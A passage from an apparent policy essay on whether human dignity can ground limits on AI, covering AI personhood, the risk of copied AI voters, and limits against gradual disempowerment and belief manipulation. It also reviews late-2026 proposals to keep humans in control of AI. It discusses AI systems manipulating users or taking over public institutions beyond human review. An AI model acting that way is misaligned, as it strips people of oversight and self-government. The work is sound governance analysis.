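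Bostrom also thinks that Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that some can gain it only if others lose it. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and nobody else had to lose theirs. Bostrom would extend recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon".

He is right that respect doesn't run out, but each new voter dilutes the political power of the others. Giving women the vote roughly doubled the electorate, but only once. Software can be copied repeatedly, so if models could vote, a company that started sixty million copies of one in a country with fifty million voters would control a majority within a day.

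Bostrom was not worried that stronger beings would enslave weaker ones, because laws and institutions already stop the tallest nine-tenths of the population from ganging up on the shortest tenth. He also expected enhanced and unenhanced people to overlap, with no sharp line between them. Neither point is as reassuring about AI systems, which could end up running those institutions. Bostrom treated superintelligent machines as a separate case. He wrote that anyone who wanted to launch one should first have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative.

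### A worth that only humans receive

Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, would not base dignity on any ability a machine could learn. She wrote in Commonweal in the summer of 2026 that before ChatGPT, many people "lazily believed" that solving abstract problems made humans special. Software can now do that too, often better. She holds that people have worth because God made them in his image, not because they are intelligent or productive. She calls dignity "something you are just given" in In Trust's *How to be human in an age of AI*.

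Sullivan's *Dignity vs. consciousness* (2026) also contrasts human minds with machines that process information. She argues that our minds grasp truth, goodness and beauty as objective features of reality. The editors of America Magazine, which published her article, gave a theological reason for the difference in *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026). They wrote that God gives people "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares", whereas Bostrom had dismissed origin as irrelevant.

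If dignity is a gift and not something people earn by being clever, they do not lose it when a machine is cleverer, and the machine does not gain it. Grasping truth is harder to reconcile with this idea because it sounds like an ability. If dignity depended on that ability, a newborn baby would lack dignity and a sufficiently good machine might have it. A Catholic can reply that the baby belongs to a kind of being that grasps truth when it develops normally, so the ability is a sign of the gift and not a condition for it.

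Critics of such views ask why belonging to a kind should matter. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for favouring one's own species without a good reason, and compared it to racism. Sullivan has a reason, but it will persuade only people who share her belief in God, and a parliament also has to make laws for people who don't.

Secular writers don't always have a better argument for human dignity. An essay in America Magazine (2026) praised Anthropic's constitution for Claude but found its case for equal human dignity "thin", because it "asserts more than it argues". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also asserts dignity without arguing for it, because its drafters left out the argument on purpose.

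In *AIs are not people*, former AI researcher Belrose (2026) tries to give a secular reason why AI can never have moral status, which is that software can be copied, reset and restored from a backup. A living creature accumulates experiences that nobody can undo, so each creature is unique. This resembles Kant's idea that something with dignity has no equivalent that could replace it, and it does not favour one species, since an octopus is unique too. But it makes dignity depend on what technology can copy. If someone made a perfect duplicate of Belrose, neither of the two would lose any dignity. A robot whose memories nobody could copy would also meet Belrose's criterion.

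There is also a practical case for basing dignity on membership in the human species. Officials can tell who is human far more easily than who is rational, and a test of reason would put infants and people with severe dementia at risk of exclusion. This is an excellent argument for including every human being, but it does not justify excluding anything else.

### Ships, rivers and digital elders

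*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by four Google DeepMind researchers, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society attaches to something to solve a problem. It proposes this approach in place of asking what AI systems really are. The bundle includes obligations the entity owes to others and obligations they owe to it. These can be separated, as with property, where someone may have a right to use a field but not to sell it. An AI system could therefore be liable to punishment without having a vote, which the paper calls "sanctionability without suffrage".

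| Entity | What others can demand of it | What it can demand | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship, in maritime law | A court can seize and sell it to pay for damage. | Nothing | Its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. |
| The Whanganui River in New Zealand, a legal person since 2017 | Nothing more. In Māori thought, it has done its duty by existing. | Guardianship | To reconcile Māori and state law over a river that Māori regard as an ancestor. |
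| An AI agent that outlives its owner (proposed) | A court could seize its funds or shut down its software. | Perhaps nothing | Nobody else may be left to hold responsible. |
| A "digital elder" that has taught a community for generations (imagined) | Advice and teaching | Care | People may come to see it as part of who they are. |

None of these arrangements depends on consciousness, and a defender of human dignity could accept them all. A similar arrangement may already exist outside the law. Naaman and Pasquale note that Anthropic recently banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Its customers therefore have a duty concerning Claude, although Claude has no rights against them.

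Leibo and colleagues run into trouble when they apply the same theory to people. They think communities confer every form of personhood, including moral personhood, and they call the difference between natural and legal persons a relic. This contradicts the first claim of McCrudden's minimum core, that people have worth merely by being human. A community that confers a status for practical reasons can also withdraw it for practical reasons, as slave-owning societies showed. One can accept the bundle theory for machines but reject it for people.

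Leibo and colleagues also list dangers to people that can arise when AI systems come to count as persons, including dehumanisation and companions that exploit their users' feelings. Wider personhood could devalue people in fairly ordinary ways. For example, a hospital that has to be considerate to its software as well as its patients has less reason to treat consideration for patients as special, and a manager could start comparing patients with software.

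In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that giving AI almost any right leads towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. They doubt that AI could keep holding only some rights without gaining the rest. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely by itself. This would in practice give the agent a company's rights, even though at least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

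Companies are a good precedent for their worry, up to a point. American law first treated companies as persons so that they could own things and make contracts, and in 2010 the Supreme Court let them spend unlimited money on independent political advertising, though they still cannot vote. Property may be the right in the bundle that needs the most attention. A court can fine an AI agent only if the agent has assets, but an agent that may keep its earnings can also spend them on lobbying. The ship avoids this problem because it pays for damage but doesn't keep the freight charges. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy could likewise cover damage caused by an AI agent without letting it grow rich.

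### Would the limits survive?

Nobody's dignity includes a right to rule others. A brilliant economist has the same dignity as the finance minister but may not set taxes, even if she would set them better. So even if the AI systems in the kindly governed society had dignity, they, like human rulers, would have no right to power that nobody could review or take away.

Limits on how people may treat AI systems would be harder to keep. If a system had dignity, erasing it to save on electricity would be hard to justify. People could still defend themselves against it. In the aircraft case, the German judges would have let the state shoot down hijackers, because doing so treats them as responsible for their own attack. A system with the capacities Kant required would be responsible in the same way. A dangerous system that had done nothing wrong would be a harder case. The German rule that dangerous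 prisoners must keep a realistic chance of release suggests pausing such a system and keeping its files.

If AI systems gained moral standing, dignity might protect people better than some rival theories. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that if standing depends on consciousness, the interests of AI systems could one day outweigh those of humans, perhaps simply by outnumbering them. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade policymakers to grant that standing, which would provide an excuse to put human needs second. Under the reasoning of the aircraft judgment, dignity does not allow lives to be weighed by adding up interests, so even a trillion contented programs could not justify sacrificing one person.

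The best objection to the kindly governed society was that its residents had no effective say in how they were governed. If AI systems had the same kind of dignity as humans, they could make the same objection to being governed by humans without a say. Counting political standing as part of dignity for one group but not the other would be inconsistent.

Humans could reply that having dignity does not entitle someone to vote everywhere. Germany's constitutional court, which bases citizens' right to vote on dignity, struck down a law in 1990 that would have let some foreign residents vote in local elections, even though they have the same dignity as Germans. But most foreigners can vote somewhere else or eventually become citizens, and a permanent class of residents with full dignity and no vote anywhere would look like a caste. A ban on AI voters might instead have to rest on the fact that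 AI systems can be copied, because anyone who could create more voters could undermine the principle of one person, one vote.

The safest time to set limits is therefore before anyone creates such systems, because a system that does not exist has no claim to be built. Bostrom's demand for a safety case applies at that point. So does Hoel and Aguirre's proposal that developers use "qualiaphobic" networks, which are designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They think only a conscious being can be a natural person, so for them such networks would largely remove the problem. The proposal might not satisfy a Kantian, who would also ask whether the system could reason about right and wrong.

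## Which concrete limits on AI could dignity support?

At least two people have tried to write down limits on AI in advance, based on dignity. In *Human Dignity*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt published twelve draft principles, presented as his review of a manifesto from the future. The ideas came from a workshop in May 2025, and Claude wrote much of the wording. Cotton-Barratt was not convinced that the text was ready to release as a manifesto, so he included his doubts when he published it.

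Five of the principles protect a person's body, mind, freedom from deception, private thoughts and possessions. Four concern wellbeing, from material security to human company. The last three cover traditional liberties, choices with real consequences, and the freedom of each person and community to decide how much technology to live with.

Cotton-Barratt likes most of these limits at first but finds problems when he examines them closely. Bodily integrity might give a woman a right to abortion, or forbid abortion if the foetus has bodily integrity too. A ban on deception by AI might stop it from playing poker. The draft protects possessions that form "an extension of self", which clearly covers clothes but might also make a trillionaire's whole fortune untaxable. A village that gives up smartphones cannot fully respect a teenager who wants one. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people like her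 could choose freely but might have to leave, which he finds "not entirely comfortable".

He still thinks the project is promising. In a very rich future, these minimum rights could be cheap to guarantee, and groups that otherwise disagree might support them. If people trusted that the minimum would hold, they would also have less reason to fight over the rest of the future. The minimum has to be settled early to have this benefit, so he does not want to leave the matter to wiser successors.

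Zhang Rongnan, a philosopher at East China Normal University, presented a more practical list at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026. The business news outlet Yicai reported it in *华东师范大学教授张容南：AI时代如何守护人类尊严* (2026). Zhang has seven principles:

1. Important decisions in justice, medicine and hiring keep a stage of human review, and anyone affected can find somebody responsible to appeal to.
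2. Products collect bodily, neural or emotional data only with specific consent that users can withdraw, and people who refuse can still use the basic functions.
3. Users can stop a system or call for help, and the system brings in a human carer when it detects signs of danger.
4. AI supports people's abilities without replacing them, so people keep chances to practise and to judge for themselves.
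5. Users can see, correct and delete the data from their dealings with AI, and companies need a second consent before they train models on private data.
6. Nobody turns a person's face, voice or body into a digital product without permission, and humanlike AI keeps reminding users that it is a machine.
7. AI never becomes the only company of old people, children or patients, and governments do not cut human services because machines are available.

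An inspector could check much of this, and could easily find out whether a device has a physical off switch, which Zhang wants for products that collect sensitive data, or whether a nursing home still employs nurses. Zhang also wants independent ethics reviews before anyone deploys a system. Only the rule about human services, out of everything on both lists, directly addresses public institutions gradually replacing people.

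Neither list includes a right to take part in government. Cotton-Barratt's principle about real consequences covers decisions "about one's own life", which the residents of the kindly governed society already make. Zhang's principles would give them human reviewers in court and human nurses, but their vote on the harbour would still have no effect. Cotton-Barratt's last principle might help them more, if a whole country counts as a community and may choose to live without AI government.

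### Decisions reserved for people

A limit on gradual disempowerment has to cover public power as well as private life. On Waldron's and Nussbaum's accounts, dignity entitles people, among other things, to votes that affect how their country is run. A rule to protect this might read: "Laws, public budgets, prison sentences and orders to use force take effect only if a human official who answers to the public has decided on them."

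A constitutional court could strike down a law or a sentence that broke this rule. Judges can easily check who signed, but it is harder to know whether that person decided anything. A minister who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An auditor could add deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the minister catches. Airports test their staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to bag scans. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

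The rule would slow decisions and sometimes make them worse. It would also need exceptions. Warships, for example, already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Officials could most easily get around the rule by signing everything put in front of them. Less obviously, they could let software draft the three options from which the minister chooses.

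### An appeal that works

Darwall's account requires somebody to answer to the person who objects, and Zhang's first principle requires nearly the same thing. A rule based on this requirement could read, "Anyone seriously affected by an automated decision can, within thirty days, put their case to a person who has the power to change the decision and must give reasons."

Claimants could enforce this themselves in an administrative court, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Governments could publish waiting times and the share of appeals that succeed. A low success rate proves little by itself, so an auditor could have experts recheck a random sample of all decisions. If the experts found mistakes in 6 per cent of the sample but only 1 per cent of appeals succeeded, the appeals process would not be working.

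If an agency makes a million decisions a year and people appeal against 5 per cent of them, it would need about thirty full-time officials to spend an hour on each appeal. But AI also makes appealing take almost no effort, since an assistant could write the appeal. If people appealed against 80 per cent of decisions, the agency would need five hundred officials. It would be tempted to let software answer the appeals and have an official paste in the reasons, which is also the easiest way to evade the rule.

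### No manipulation of beliefs

Kant's borrower could get his loan only because the lender did not know his promise to repay was false. That suggests a rule: "Nobody may use an AI system to change what people believe or want by a method that would stop working if they understood it." An AI could still bluff at poker, because players know that their opponents bluff and bluffing works anyway. A shopping assistant could not invent a shortage, even to sell a ten-euro phone case, where the harm would be too small for the EU's present ban to apply.

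Consumer regulators and electoral commissions could enforce the rule if they had access to the systems. They could compare the beliefs of a system's users with those of non-users, then explain the method to the users and see whether the effect fades. Small effects would be very hard to detect. In a close race between two candidates, a system that moved half a percentage point of the vote would shift 250,000 votes in a country with fifty million voters. A regulator would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. A company with a billion users could run the test easily, so regulators would depend on its data.

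The main drawback of the rule against manipulation is the danger to free speech. Cotton-Barratt worries that an interest group might capture the systems meant to protect people's beliefs, leaving people no good way to escape. The easiest way to evade the rule is to manipulate people with true statements. For example, an assistant could mention every delay on the public railway and none on the line its owner runs. This would break the rule, because it wouldn't influence passengers if they knew about the selection, but no single conversation would reveal it.

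### A guaranteed share

The German subsistence judgment guaranteed people the money they need to take part in society, but it did not guarantee them any influence when they take part. A stronger rule might read: "Every resident has an equal claim to a fixed part of the state's revenue from AI, and every citizen has an equal vote on how to spend the rest." Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

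A fixed share of income is very different from a fixed amount. Suppose a basic income starts at 30 per cent of average income and then rises only with prices. If average income grows tenfold after inflation, the payment falls to 3 per cent of the average. Recipients can still buy the same food, but they will struggle to outbid others for land or to pay for a political campaign.

Courts can order a government to pay money, provided the right to it is in the constitution. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on the annual budget like other spending.

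An accountant can measure the money, but turnout is a poor measure of participation because people may vote in elections that change nothing. Researchers could instead compare places with very close elections to see whether policy differed depending on who won, which it never would in the kindly governed society.

Taxpayers pay the cost, and companies could most easily avoid it by reporting their profits in another country. A government could also use the payments to pressure the people who live on them.

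### No transfer that people cannot undo

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its Treaty of Lisbon ruling that voters only lend their power to representatives. Today's voters have no more right than their representatives to give that power away permanently, because children and people not yet born will have the same standing as today's voters. This supports a fifth rule: "No public body may transfer a power to an AI system unless people could take it back within a year and use it competently."

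A legal right to take back a power is worthless if nobody is still competent to exercise that power. Ministries could hold drills, switching off an AI system for a week every two years while an auditor records what goes wrong. If a ministry failed two drills, the transfer of power to the system would lapse. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Zhang's fourth principle, about keeping chances to practise, applies the same idea to individuals.

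A court could block a transfer until parliament had provided for drills. The state would pay people to keep a skill that it may never need, much like paying an insurance premium. An agency that once had a thousand assessors might keep a hundred, each of whom could train nine more during the year.

The easiest way to evade this limit is to let systems become dependent on one another. The tax office's software might supply data to the software that pays benefits, which might supply data to the courts. Each ministry could pass its own drill while the other systems kept running, although no one could replace all three at once. Some drills would therefore have to cover several ministries together, and these would be the most expensive and unpopular.

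### How the five limits score

| Limit | Determinacy | Added content | Priority | Reach | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for people | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Pass |
| Working human appeal | Pass | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fail | Pass |
| Ban on manipulating beliefs | Doubtful | Fail | Pass | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Guaranteed share | Doubtful | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful | Pass |
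| No irreversible transfer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Doubtful |

Dignity does not fully determine how these limits apply. Two auditors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a minister who spent four minutes on a recommendation had really made the decision. The manipulation rule would also cover some flattery, because a calculated compliment works less well on people who know it is calculated, yet few would want to outlaw a practice salespeople have used for centuries. Nor does dignity determine whether the fixed part of the guaranteed share should be 5 or 50 per cent.

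One test of dignity as a basis for limits on AI is whether it adds anything to other principles. The usual reason for allowing appeals is that the first decision may be wrong, and that reason does not depend on dignity. Dignity adds only a hearing for people who were correctly refused. Equality already supports sharing the proceeds of AI, but dignity explains more clearly why someone who wasted last year's payment, or is in prison, still gets this year's. Dignity adds nothing to the ban on manipulation, because autonomy forbids the same conduct.

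Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value people give up to keep a limit, the greater the incentive to evade it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Limits that reserve decisions for humans are the most vulnerable, because each exception, like the one for missiles, makes the next easier to defend. Agencies usually weaken a right of appeal without abolishing it, by letting the queue grow until people give up.

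A ban on manipulation protects culture and elections, but it doesn't help people whose jobs or offices have disappeared. The guaranteed share gives people income and a vote, but the vote matters only if the people they elect still make decisions. The appeal fails the test of reach because it can correct one person's case without giving anyone influence over the rules.

The rule against manipulation is hard to enforce because people who have been successfully manipulated don't know it, so they don't complain. The rule about irreversible transfers is hard to enforce because nobody has lost anything when the transfer takes place. A German voter might persuade the Constitutional Court to hear her anyway, but in most countries enforcement would depend on an auditor or on opposition politicians, who may want to use the same software when they win.

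The rule about irreversible transfers scores best largely because it requires less than the others. Nobody has to decide how much AI a government should use, because a majority can automate almost everything as long as the next majority can reverse the decision.

### Would another principle do better?

Each of these limits can also be justified on grounds other than dignity, and sometimes those grounds give a clearer rule. For manipulation, autonomy gives a clearer rule because a regulator can ask whether someone's choice was her own without first settling what gives her worth. Autonomy is less helpful for decisions reserved for humans. If every voter freely chose to let an AI system write the budget, autonomy alone would give a court little reason to interfere.

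Freedom from domination fits public power better. Philip Pettit, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), argues that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. Under his "tough luck test", you should be able to regard a public decision that goes against you as bad luck and not as the work of a will that nobody controls. A family whose street gets a new bus depot can see it this way if the council might have chosen another street and voters can replace the council, but the port's residents cannot see the decisions made for them this way. Freedom from domination identifies what is wrong with the kindly governed society more directly than dignity does, and it supports both the appeal and the rule about irreversible transfers.

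The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit's ideal is impossible to satisfy, because enough of your neighbours could always band together and overpower you. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object instead to standing below another person. This objection clearly applies if a few executives control the systems that run a country. But if nobody controls the systems, and they are not persons themselves, it is hard to say whom the residents stand below. Kolodny's idea therefore gives a stronger reason to limit the owners of AI than to limit AI that has no effective owner.

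Democratic legitimacy gives the clearest rule for decisions reserved for humans, which is that people whom voters can remove must make them. Dignity doesn't settle who must decide, because philosophers who agree about dignity may disagree about democracy. Kant, for example, denied most people the vote. Democratic legitimacy has a gap, however, because a majority might vote to abolish democracy. Many democrats reply that no majority may take away the next majority's vote. They usually defend this by appealing to the equal standing of every citizen, including those who were outvoted and those too young to vote, which is very close to what Waldron means by dignity.

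Rules based on safety alone are the easiest to test. Engineers can measure how often a system makes dangerous mistakes and set a maximum. Safety is also a reason for people to keep the ability to switch a system off. But a limit based only on safety lapses once the system is safe enough, and it should lapse earlier if the system saves more lives than it endangers.

The rivals differ most from dignity when giving up a limit would bring large benefits. If permanent AI government would add two years to everyone's life, safety would favour accepting it, and autonomy would allow it if people agreed. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote, so he could in principle accept that some people lose their share of control if this frees many more from domination. For example, if agitators used a small province as a base for threatening the rest of the country, putting only that province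 under AI rule might reduce domination overall, and a majority might vote for it.

The German judges in the aircraft case understood dignity to forbid the state from sacrificing some people to help others. It is the only one of these principles that explains why the province's inhabitants should keep their vote even if everyone else would be freer without it. It also explains the guaranteed minimum, since a government may not let one person starve on the grounds that the money would do more good elsewhere. Philosophers who prefer to talk about equal rights can reach the same conclusion, but they too must explain why those rights hold even when overriding them would do more good.

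### Control without dignity

Politicians and companies are already proposing to keep people in control of AI, mostly for reasons other than dignity. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

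Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI when questioned by the MP Liam Byrne, who published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI must serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

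Burnham justified these principles mainly on safety grounds, quoting a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham added that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

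In the Prime Minister's Office's official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham adds a democratic reason, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The word "dignity" does not appear in the announcement.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they want to preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. These reasons are closer to autonomy and self-government than to safety alone. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a further argument, that even a perfectly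 aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, which sounds as absolute as any rule in German constitutional law. But their limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

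Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published proposals for AI legislation the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) begins its case with the danger that people will misuse AI or lose control of it. Faisal reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer.

These proposals are more urgent than the five limits, and some are easier to act on, since a regulator can demand an incident report without a theory of human worth. But they mostly address a different danger. A country could satisfy all four of Burnham's principles and still let safe, closely monitored software take over its ministries. Burnham's first principle, as worded in the announcement, is that "AI does what we want", which doesn't specify who "we" are. AI that follows a prime minister's every order is under human control,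 even if nobody else has any influence over it.

OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as its main measure of capability. This measure has a similar gap, because a model would get the same score whether it advised the tax office or ran it with full authority.
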